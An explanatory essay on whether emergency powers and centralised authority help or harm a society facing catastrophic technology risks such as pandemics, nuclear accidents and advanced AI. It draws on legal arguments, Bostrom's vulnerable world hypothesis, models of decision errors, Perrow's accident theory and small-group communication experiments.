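# Emergency powers and long-term resilience in governing catastrophic technology risks

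## The question and how it can be tested

Emergency powers let a government's executive branch act in a crisis with fewer checks than usual from parliament, courts or regional governments. States have long used them in floods, riots, wars and epidemics. People who study catastrophic technology risks (engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and reactors, advanced artificial intelligence) now ask whether emergency powers would also help against these risks.

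When a threat is spreading fast, a government can act at once through a single authority or use the ordinary route through legislatures, regions and firms, which might take months. The US Commerce Department did the former in June 2026, when it forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models. But legislatures, regions and firms will also have to face the next threat, which may look nothing like the present one, and bypassing them now may leave them weaker when it comes. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions both how to survive a specific AI emergency and how to change AI governance afterwards with something better than "shallow, local patches".

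What happens after an emergency matters even more if governments reform only after disasters. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants at the United Nations, the US Congress and the European Commission. Several said that the governance of global catastrophic risks, meaning hazards ruinous to all of humanity, is reactive, and that better systems appear only after a sizeable disaster. If they are right, the people who run an emergency also write much of the policy for the years after it.

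### The terms

An emergency power is authority that an executive may use only in a declared or claimed crisis, with fewer of the usual checks. For example, a health minister might close factories by decree, without a vote in parliament. *Securing Democracy*, a comparative study of such powers in Europe, uses much the same definition. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that activates these powers. A president who declares one after an earthquake, for example, may immediately requisition private trucks. Most national constitutions provide for states of emergency.

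A government can also use emergency powers without declaring an emergency. Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) distinguish states that officially proclaim an emergency from states whose executives take emergency measures under unwritten principles without proclaiming one. Their paper for the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, also points out that ordinary public-health law in some countries already allows drastic containment, so governments there have less need to declare an emergency. The number of declarations is therefore a poor measure of how much power governments used.

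Centralisation means moving decisions from many bodies (regions, legislatures, firms) to one. *The Politics of Crisis Management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) describes how the Dutch government took the fire and medical emergency services away from the municipalities and pooled them in 25 safety regions, after a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede in 2000 and a bar fire in Volendam killed 14 young people. This change was permanent and made by ordinary statute, without emergency powers. A law can also grant emergency powers without centralising, for example by letting every mayor impose a curfew. Boin and colleagues write of a "centralization reflex", the idea that governments manage a crisis better when power sits at the top. How common the reflex is and whether it is sound are separate questions.

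Acute response is what people do from when they detect a threat until they contain the immediate harm, such as tracing and isolating the first hundred cases of a new disease. The corresponding phase in China's Emergency Response Law is "response and rescue", which comes after prevention and early warning and before reconstruction, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

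Resilience is the capacity to absorb, recover from and learn from shocks, including ones nobody foresaw. Spare beds and cross-trained staff, for example, make a hospital network more resilient because they help in a fire as much as in an epidemic. Definitions vary, so conclusions about "resilience" from different authors may not concern the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts measures that prevent shocks, such as screening synthetic DNA orders. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, uses the word far more narrowly, for humanity's chance of escaping extinction once a global catastrophe has struck. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers the most useful distinction here. It defines coping capacity as the short-term ability to respond to a disruption and recover from it, and adaptive capacity as the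 longer-term ability to plan for future challenges. An emergency power could plausibly raise a society's coping capacity while lowering its adaptive capacity.

Unforeseen shocks are the hard part of the definition, because a country can be well prepared for every risk it has listed and still have little resilience. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise a New Zealand government draft on long-term resilience for covering familiar local hazards but leaving out nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics.

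Moral hazard is taking less care because one expects someone else to bear the loss or come to the rescue. For example, a power company might skip backup generators because it expects the army to bring some. The related idea of risk compensation is behaving less cautiously because a protection makes one feel safer, even if nobody else will bear the loss or come to the rescue. For example, a driver might brake later in a car with better brakes.

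### Three claims in one

The popular worry is that emergency powers allow faster action now but cause harm later. This combines three claims, and evidence for any one of them does not settle the other two.

1. Central power acts faster. The measure is time, for example the days from detection to the first binding order.
2. Central power gives better results in the acute response. The measure is harm, often excess mortality: deaths from all causes above the number one would expect in normal times.
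3. Central power leaves a society worse prepared for the next shock. The ideal measure is how the society fares next time. Since that may be decades off, researchers mostly have to settle for signs of it, such as surveys of trust, the length of time the powers lasted, or what firms and towns spend on precautions.

Speed helps only if the order is a good one. A single authority can close the wrong border in an afternoon, a mistake that a slower body might have caught. A good result during the crisis also does not establish how well things will go in the years after it.

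Governments face a trade-off only if central power both saves lives in the crisis and damages preparedness later. If central power saves no lives, a government has no reason to accept the later damage and should avoid centralizing. If it saves lives and does no lasting damage, the government doesn't have to choose between saving lives now and being prepared later.

To measure the later harm from emergency rule, one also has to compare the society that results with the same society after a weaker response to the same threat, because a disaster that a government fails to contain can wreck trust and institutions too. The comparison might even favour emergency rule. Crises sometimes lead to lasting protection, as when the Dutch built the Delta Works, a large system of sea defences, after the floods of 1953 killed 1,836 people.

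### How the later damage would happen

Emergency powers could weaken later preparedness in four ways: the powers may outlast the emergency, the government may lose trust by using them, precaution may weaken, and the government may set rules too hastily.

The most familiar worry is that government power grows in a crisis and does not fall back to its earlier level, a pattern usually called a ratchet. Lodge and Mennicken, in the magazine *risk&regulation*, argue that the power to end an exception matters as much as the power to decide on one, since a government that keeps its exceptional powers can go on sidelining opposition. The standard remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Lasting emergency powers affect preparedness because parliaments and courts that have lost the habit of checking the executive will probably catch fewer of its errors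 in the next crisis.

A government also loses trust when it gives orders without the usual debate. Lodge and Mennicken describe how regulators can lose legitimacy when an emergency exposes their lack of capacity. They add that an inquiry afterwards may repair relations or make them worse, especially where people think the powers fell harder on some groups than others. Fewer people might then follow instructions in the next emergency, even sensible ones.

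Emergency powers could also reduce precaution, through both moral hazard and risk compensation. A town that has seen the national government take over in every flood has less reason to maintain its own dykes. This effect is easy to overdiagnose, because private precaution is low for other reasons too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats robustness against AI failures as a public good, because everyone benefits while the firm that slows down or keeps standby capacity pays the cost. Firms in that position would underinvest even if no government had ever rescued anyone. To demonstrate moral hazard, a study therefore has to show that people took less care *because* they expected help, not just that they were poorly prepared.

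Haste causes harm through the rules written during a crisis. Lodge and Mennicken write that crisis rooms receive little information from the front line, and that the sense of urgency crowds out debate and long-term thinking. Rules written there suit the current crisis, but if they stay in force, they can tie up money and attention that a different threat would need. Alivizatos and colleagues recommend drafting emergency decrees in normal times, so that people can weigh competing interests without hurry. They acknowledge that this has limits, since many states wrote special laws for the coronavirus, including several that already had wide emergency powers.

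A practical reason to distinguish the channels is that they need different remedies. For example, a sunset clause ends an emergency power that would otherwise linger, but it doesn't address a town's expectation of rescue.

### Why pandemics and nuclear technology, and where they fit badly

No AI catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war is on record, so writers on the subject draw lessons from other fields. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that the case for the comparison often rests on the size of the possible harm. Mengesha adds pandemic preparedness because it too involves rare but catastrophic events and requires many organisations to respond together. Both fields already have systems for coordinating a response. The International Health Regulations require states to report danger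 signals within fixed times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which avoids disputes over terms during an emergency. COVID-19 also provides a large number of cases to study, which is rare in this subject. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* counts at least 125 governments that declared a state of emergency over it.

Nuclear technology offers few cases. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, studied how organisations learn from rare events and described a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. After a single dramatic accident, people may agree on an explanation long before anyone knows whether it is true. Politics also shapes the record. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence?* points out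 that states adopted the non-proliferation instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. An arrangement's survival is therefore weak evidence that it was the best one available.

Emergencies also differ in speed. An epidemic grows over weeks, a missile arrives in minutes, and some emergencies build up so gradually that no single event marks their start. Mengesha expects AI incidents to combine greater severity with shorter response times, which would leave little room to learn by doing, which is how the older regimes developed. AI harms are also harder to delimit than an outbreak or a reactor accident. Hatz adds that AI is software, that private firms dominate it, and that no shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. How much these differences weaken the comparison depends on the kind of AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer,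 2024) suggests that nuclear-style arrangements may suit systems that threaten broad harm, are expensive to acquire and depend on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. It suggests that genetic engineering may be the closer model for AI that is dangerous and easy to get.

The historical record is least useful for the worst cases, which allow no recovery. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, an event that caused human extinction would be unprecedented. Every disaster in the data is one that people survived and could learn from. The possibility of extinction also changes how emergency measures should be weighed. Damage to later preparedness counts against a measure only if people survive, so a threat of extinction strengthens the argument for acting fast, provided that fast central action does improve the odds of survival.

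### The selection problem

Comparing countries that used emergency powers with countries that did not can mislead, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. If more people died in the countries that used the powers, that would not show that the powers caused the deaths. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, mainly because they were already ill when they arrived.

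An invented example shows how badly a simple comparison of death rates can mislead. Suppose emergency orders cut deaths by a fifth wherever governments issue them, but governments issue them only in severe outbreaks, which would otherwise kill 100 people per million. They handle milder outbreaks, which kill 50 per million, under ordinary law. The comparison then shows 80 deaths per million with emergency orders and 50 without, so the orders appear to raise deaths by 60 per cent. The comparison can also make emergency orders look more effective than they are. A rich, well-organised state may both issue them quickly and have good hospitals, and the orders may then be credited with saving lives that the hospitals saved.

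Leaders' motives, like the severity of a crisis, can make an emergency's effects hard to isolate. Boin and colleagues stress that a crisis depends on a group of people perceiving an urgent threat. Leaders who want more power may be readier to call a situation a crisis, or may wait until a problem has grown into one. If they would have weakened the courts anyway, a study could wrongly attribute the damage to the emergency. Legal tradition matters too. Alivizatos and colleagues note that Sweden and Finland can deal with emergencies quite differently despite having very similar constitutional models.

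Researchers have partial remedies. They can adjust for differences they have measured, or follow the same country before and after an emergency declaration. The best remedy is to find cases where something unrelated to the danger determined who received the powers. Each remedy depends on an assumption that a sceptic can dispute, usually that no important difference remains unmeasured.

### What each kind of evidence can show

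A formal model derives consequences from assumptions about what each party knows and wants. It can prove that a trade-off is possible and identify the factors that determine it, such as how fast the threat grows compared with how often a lone decision-maker errs. It cannot show how large those quantities are, and its results apply to actual governments only if its assumptions fit them.

Experiments deal with the selection problem directly. When a researcher randomly chooses which groups get a leader, the groups differ beforehand only by chance. But experiments are less realistic, because participants play for small sums over an hour or two, and no one can randomly choose which countries declare an emergency. Experiments are therefore best for testing mechanisms, such as whether a leader speeds up a group's decision or whether a promise of protection makes people careless.

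Cross-country statistics use data on real deaths under real governments, and they can estimate the size of an effect. But they are fully subject to the selection problem, and they describe the average disaster, which is much smaller than the ones that matter most here. They also measure deaths during a crisis better than preparedness ten years later. There is very little data for AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work for AI risks.

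Case histories are the best source on the channels because they can show who gave an order, what they knew at the time, and why a temporary rule was still in place a decade later. They cannot show what would have happened otherwise, a limitation that Hatz finds nuclear researchers themselves acknowledge. Boin and colleagues likewise say that their account cannot establish a causal link between the growing talk of crisis in the Netherlands and the growth of executive crisis powers. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim, since one government that handed its powers back on time is enough to disprove the claim that none ever does.

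## Arguments and models for concentrating or dispersing authority

### Deference to the executive

The best-known legal argument for strong emergency powers came out of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Terror in the Balance*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that a government should have wide latitude to adjust policies and liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy or block it on constitutional grounds. In *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, Posner states a broader "deference thesis", that legislatures and other institutions should also defer to the executive.

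Posner and Vermeule's argument starts from a trade-off between security and liberty. Beyond some point, a society can have more security only by giving up some liberty. Searching every traveller's bag, for example, finds more bombs but invades more privacy. An attack makes security more valuable, so the best balance shifts towards it. Posner and Vermeule think the executive will on average choose the new balance best, because it knows more about security and can act faster. They accept that presidents make mistakes, but see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve the result when that happens.

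This comparison weakens several familiar criticisms. A review of the book by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists three that Posner and Vermeule try to rebut: that executives panic, that elected majorities make minorities bear the burden, and that each emergency ratchets executive power upwards. Panic, for example, is a reason to distrust the executive only if judges and legislators stay calmer, but they follow the same news and may panic too.

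The comparison does not answer an objection from the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, to whom Posner's essay responds. Holmes argues that firm rules are most valuable in a crisis, so an executive that has to follow rules will choose better policies than one that doesn't. When an engine catches fire, for example, pilots go through a checklist, because frightened people in a hurry forget things. The best reply is that a checklist covers only the emergencies its writers foresaw. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one that happened because the operators followed the instructions from their training. Holmes is probably right about emergencies that recur, such as floods and influenza, but the case for discretion is stronger in emergencies that nobody has rehearsed.

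Deference also assumes that leaders ask for power because the danger requires it. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes this in a BBC essay on what he calls the "stomp reflex". According to CSER's notice *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), Kemp argues that politicians have tended to seek more power in crises and were doing so again during the pandemic. When he discussed the subject on Australian radio that August, CSER described the worry that strict rules from extraordinary circumstances may quickly become the norm.

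Defenders of deference can answer that seeking more power proves little about a government's motives, since a government facing a real threat would seek it too. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied what governments do after natural disasters and concluded that some probably use the disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They found that basic human rights suffer more when a state of emergency is easier to call. They also found that presidential democracies save more lives in disasters than parliamentary ones. This fits Posner and Vermeule's view of the executive, although the two kinds of democracy also differ in many other ways.

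If leaders fairly often invent emergencies as pretexts, a country could keep strong emergency powers but make them hard to invoke, and it could review their use afterward. American courts have mostly deferred to the government at the height of a crisis and asserted themselves once the danger eased, which does not delay the acute response. Such review comes too late for people the government has already wronged, but a leader who expects it has less to gain from inventing an emergency.

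### Inventions that could be fatal

Posner and Vermeule wrote about attacks that a country survives, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technologies that a civilisation might not survive. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

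An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his main example, Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Sooner or later somebody would, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

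- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a strongly disapproved act virtually impossible.
- No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours very strong control. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it is then about 63 per cent a year. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attempts. Ordinary policing stops a far smaller share, because it catches many offenders only afterwards.

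Bostrom considers four remedies (The Next Web, 2019): restricting technological development, narrowing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He concludes that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would take far more policing and global governance than exist now, including real-time surveillance of the whole world to guard against weapons that anyone could make. For narrower dangers he suggests milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service so that laboratories don't own the machines.

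Bostrom writes that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. In those scenarios, a government that acquired its powers by declaring an emergency would acquire them too late. His argument therefore supports permanent control rather than emergency powers, and permanent control is a much greater demand on a free society than a few months of decrees.

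His story also shows how a single country's central control could fail. He imagines President Roosevelt banning nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists barred from the work speculate about the reason, some guess correctly, and some of those tell others. Even if nobody in America talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery, so a national ban might delay the secret's spread but would not prevent it.

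Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. One drawback is that a world authority strong enough to stop every bomb-maker could do immense harm if the wrong people ran it. Bostrom says explicitly that other strong considerations should also be weighed. He replies to people who fear surveillance that even they would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. But nobody can know how dangerous a technology is before it is invented, so a government would have to judge that necessity on a forecast.

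### Learning from error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted such forecasts. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares two strategies against risk. Anticipation, which he called "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*), means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means dealing with dangers once they have appeared. A ban on a suspect drug is anticipation, whereas a pharmaceutical industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

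Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because, unlike anticipation, it doesn't depend on a correct forecast. People also learn from small errors, so a society that permits none loses those lessons. He added that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it elsewhere, and that people who no longer face a danger may cope worse if it returns. This last argument is an early version of the claim that central protection leaves a society less prepared.

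Wildavsky largely conceded the objection that people can learn from their errors only if they survive them, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had written that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But Wildavsky did not think every frightening accident belonged in this class. Days after Three Mile Island, he denied in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that the breakdown refuted his view, arguing that mistakes and accidents are part of life.

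Bostrom and Wildavsky agree on what to do about a danger known to be unrecoverable, but they disagree about how many such dangers exist and how well an authority could identify them in advance. An authority that treats every unfamiliar invention as potentially catastrophic will forbid many beneficial ones, including protective technologies. This matters even on Bostrom's account, because he writes that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology becomes affordable.

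Central governments can pursue resilience as well as anticipation, although Wildavsky associated anticipation with a central mind. For example, they can keep a national stockpile of masks or quarantine a city after an outbreak has begun. The more specific advantage of dispersing authority is that people can learn by comparing the results when regions respond in different ways. If every region follows the same order, people learn how that order turned out but little about the alternatives.

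### Which errors each structure makes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models how the arrangement of decision-makers affects their mistakes. Two bodies evaluate proposals, and each can reject a good proposal or accept a bad one. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if both bodies approve it, one after the other. In a polyarchy, either body can approve a proposal alone, and if one rejects it, the other still considers it.

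If each body approves a given proposal with probability *p*, and the two err independently, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*². A polyarchy approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*). A polyarchy therefore accepts more good proposals and more bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each body approves 80 per cent of good emergency measures and 30 per cent of bad ones:

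| Who decides | Good measures approved | Bad measures approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 80% | 30% |
| Two bodies, both must approve (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% |
| Two bodies, either may approve (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% |

The best structure depends on how common and how harmful each kind of error is. If half of all proposals are good, and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, the polyarchy does better whenever a body is more likely to reject a good proposal than to accept a bad one. In the table, a body rejects 20 per cent of the good proposals and accepts 30 per cent of the bad ones, so it is better to require a second approval.

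A minister who rules by decree counts as a single decision-maker rather than a hierarchy, because nobody else has to approve. Emergency powers usually remove a hurdle, such as a vote in parliament, which moves a country from the table's second row to its first. More good measures pass, and the number of bad ones that pass more than triples. Taking decisions away from regions that could each have acted alone moves a country from the third row to the first, so fewer measures of both kinds pass. Governments often do both at once, and the two changes have opposite effects on error. The comparison with regions is loose, however, because a region can close only its own schools, while in the model a proposal that either body approves goes ahead for everyone.

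Dispersing the power to take an action makes the action more likely, whereas dispersing the power to veto it makes it less likely. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy in which either of two bodies can veto a proposal produces the same decisions as a hierarchy in which both must approve it. If any one of fifty laboratories may publish a dangerous discovery, the discovery will probably get out, as the secret does in Bostrom's story. Letting any one of them block publication would probably prevent this, though useful discoveries may stay hidden too. A country can therefore disperse authority and still be cautious if the authority it disperses is the power to veto.

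These results assume that bodies judge proposals the same way in either structure. When Sah and Stiglitz let them choose their own standards, bodies in a polyarchy become stricter, because each knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that another body has already rejected some of the proposals it sees. In one version of the model, this reverses an earlier result, and the polyarchy does better when most proposals are bad. An official with no one above or beside them ought to be more careful because nobody will recheck their approvals either, but the model assumes that people respond sensibly to the lack of a check.

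Many real decisions lie between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees and weigh the gain from more thorough evaluation against its cost. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, finds that simple majority rule is best when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and the proposals are of average quality. When the proposals are worse, a committee should require more than a simple majority. If a crisis produces many bad proposals, this is an argument for requiring more votes during the crisis, as long as the extra votes can be collected quickly.

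Sah also considers effects over many years, comparing a society to a fortune that several investment managers of varying ability look after. Handing everything to one manager leaves the average return unchanged but makes returns much more volatile, since nobody can fully tell the good managers from the bad beforehand. Sah offers Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda as the two ends of the range. Volatility does lasting harm if there is a threshold below which a society can't easily recover, because one very bad ruler can push it below that threshold. This supports the claim that central power leaves a society worse prepared, though only on average and because of its worst cases. Sah leaves out several other considerations, and Posner and Vermeule would dispute his assumption that average performance is equal.

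### Perrow's dilemma

Sah and Stiglitz treat proposals as separate, but in a nuclear or chemical plant, one decision changes the situation for the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that running such systems involves contradictory requirements. His theory, set out in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, rests on two properties. A system is tightly coupled if its processes are fast, follow a fixed order and leave little slack, so that a failure in one part spreads to others. It is complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers and operators did not expect. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

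Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to confer and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires local control, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures interacting. A plant with both properties needs both kinds of control, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible to provide together. He found that designers and managers of risky systems tended to err towards centralisation, and he saw no clear way out except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. Scott Sagan later applied Perrow's theory to near-accidents with American nuclear weapons.

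An epidemic can pose the same dilemma over whether to concentrate or disperse authority. Infections cross regional borders within days, so one region's delay harms its neighbours, but a local doctor may be the only person who can see why an outbreak keeps returning to one factory.

Researchers of "high reliability organisations" replied that some organisations combine centralised and decentralised authority. On an American aircraft carrier a strict chain of command runs the ship, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues object that the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when aircraft could wait or divert. The system was therefore loosely coupled and did not pose Perrow's problem. They also point out that the sailor can only stop a landing, not order one. This is Sah and Stiglitz's dispersed veto, and it works because stopping is simple and usually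 safe. Stopping is less safe when the danger continues by itself, as with a spreading virus.

Local knowledge has limits too. Dulac and colleagues describe the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected one another. They still think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considered only backups as a way to make systems safer, and backups add complexity. Engineers can instead loosen the coupling between a system's parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes a crash. If a government can loosen coupling before a crisis, for instance by making sure each region can run its hospitals without the others, it has less need to choose between central and local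 control during it.

### A worked example

One formula can combine the speed of a threat and the chance of error. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Acute loss = 100 × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) × [1 + *p*(*m* − 1)]

The 100 is the loss if the right response began at once. The loss then doubles at a fixed interval until someone responds. The last factor allows for error, where *p* is the chance that the response is wrong and *m*, which is 5 here, is how many times larger a wrong response makes the loss. Suppose a central body takes 2 days to respond and is wrong 30 per cent of the time, while dispersed bodies that must agree first take 6 days and are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

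| Doubling time | Central body | Dispersed bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 311 | 396 |
| 20 days | 236 | 172 |

When the threat doubles every 4 days, the central body's delay multiplies the loss by 1.41 and its errors multiply it by 2.2, for a total loss of 311. The dispersed bodies' delay multiplies the loss by 2.83 and their errors by 1.4, for a total of 396. When the threat doubles every 20 days, delay adds little to the loss and accuracy matters more, so the dispersed bodies have the smaller loss. The two arrangements have equal losses when the threat doubles about every 6 days.

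The central body's advantage in the fast case is not very robust. It disappears if the body's chance of error is 45 per cent rather than 30, or if a wrong response by the dispersed bodies only doubles the loss, which could happen if some regions get it right and the others copy them. Dispersed bodies also do not always need 6 days. Sah notes that coordination almost always causes delay, which probably does more harm the faster things change, but regions that can act without one another's consent may not have to wait at all.

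Suppose people expect three more crises after the first, and central action in the first adds an extra loss *d* to each, perhaps because towns that expect rescue take fewer precautions. In the fast case, central action saves about 85 in the first crisis. The three later crises cancel that saving if *d* exceeds about 28, which is only 9 per cent of the 311 lost under central action in the first. With ten later crises, the limit falls to about 8. In the slow case, central action already loses more in the first crisis, so any extra loss later strengthens the case against it. But *d* could also be negative, meaning that central action reduces later losses, since a long disaster can do lasting damage too.

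If the first crisis would kill everyone under the dispersed response but not under the central one, *d* does not affect the comparison, however large it is, because later damage matters only to survivors. More generally, one has to multiply the later benefits of dispersal by the chance of surviving to enjoy them.

The same reasoning can favour dispersing authority when several crises could be fatal, for example if Bostrom's urn holds more than one black ball. Suppose central action raises the chance of surviving the first crisis from 90 to 95 per cent, but its lasting damage lowers the chance of surviving each of the next three from 95 to 93 per cent. The chance of surviving all four is then about 76 per cent with central action and 77 per cent without it.

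## Experiments on centralised groups and on promised protection

In the model of speed and error above, a central body acts sooner than dispersed bodies and makes more mistakes. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1940s by giving small groups a problem and controlling who may talk to whom. Other experiments test whether people try less hard once they learn that something may protect them.

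### Wheels and circles

The classic experiment is in Leavitt (1949), *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, an MIT thesis that was the basis for a well-known 1951 paper. Leavitt seated five students around a table with partitions between them. Each held a card with five symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The students had to find it by passing notes through slots, some of which Leavitt blocked. In the "wheel", four students could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the "circle", each student could write to two neighbours, and nobody was in the centre. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

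On paper the circle should have been faster, because several pairs can swap information at once. In practice the wheel did better on every measure except enjoyment:

| Measure (mean) | Circle | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution | 50.4 seconds | 32.0 seconds |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 8.0 |
| Errors per group, all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors per group, last 8 problems | 7.6 | 0.6 |
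| Enjoyment of the job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 46.7 |

By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups had usually settled into a routine in which the outer students sent in their symbols and the central student sent back the answer. The circle groups never found a stable routine. The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks in the table. Times varied widely, and students spent most of each trial writing and passing notes, so Leavitt concluded that the experiment had not really tested the patterns for speed.

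One wheel group made most of the wheel's errors because its central student mistook the others' information for answers and passed it on to everyone. The median wheel group made only 4 errors, against 14 for the median circle group. The wheel was usually more accurate, but relying on one decision-maker meant that one person's misunderstanding could mislead the whole group.

The circle groups also had strengths that could help a group adapt to change. They corrected 61 per cent of their errors, a larger share than groups in any other pattern. When Leavitt asked how the group could do better, 17 answers from the circle groups proposed planning or organising, compared with 3 from the wheel groups. Most people in the wheel had little to do and couldn't see the whole problem, so they had less reason to think about how to improve the system.

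Christie, Luce and Macy (1952) continued this work at MIT in *Communication and learning in task-oriented groups*. In the group's best-known variation, people looked for a marble colour they all had. The first marbles had plain colours, but later ones were cloudy and streaked, so two people might describe the same marble differently. Errors rose in both the circle and wheel groups. The circle groups gradually agreed on names for the colours and made fewer errors, while the wheel groups improved much less. People at the edge of a wheel cannot compare descriptions with each other, and the person in the centre may not realise that two different words mean the same marble.

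Leavitt's result and the marble result together produced the popular lesson that centralised groups are fast at routine tasks and bad at adapting. A much larger experiment contradicts the claim that they adapt badly. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, had 1,620 people solve a fictional murder in fifteen-minute trials. Participants searched for clues, shared them with their neighbours in a network and could see their neighbours' answers. Early clues pointed to the wrong suspect and later ones to the right one, so a group had to abandon an answer most of its members already believed. The researchers randomly assigned people to positions in seven networks, some more centralised than others.

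The more centralised networks adapted better. People at the edge had little contact with each other, so they felt less pressure to agree and were more willing to change their minds. The people in the centre then noticed their new answers and spread them. This advantage disappeared when the centre influenced the edge without hearing from it.

The marble groups also had a two-way wheel, so the direction of messages cannot explain why they did badly. The kind of difficulty they faced is probably the reason. A clue that clears a suspect means the same thing to everyone, and one well-placed person can recognise its importance. But people have to work out a shared vocabulary to describe cloudy marbles, which takes many conversations. An emergency may involve either difficulty. A laboratory result showing that a virus spreads through the air is like the clue, while the first reports of an unfamiliar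 illness, which each hospital describes in its own way, are more like the marbles.

The most useful finding for emergency powers is the need for two-way communication. A decree sends instructions out quickly but brings no information in, and Lodge and Mennicken's observation that people in crisis rooms hear little from the front line suggests that this information often fails to reach them. A government could therefore centralise decisions and still adapt well if local officials could report that an order was failing and expect someone to act on the report.

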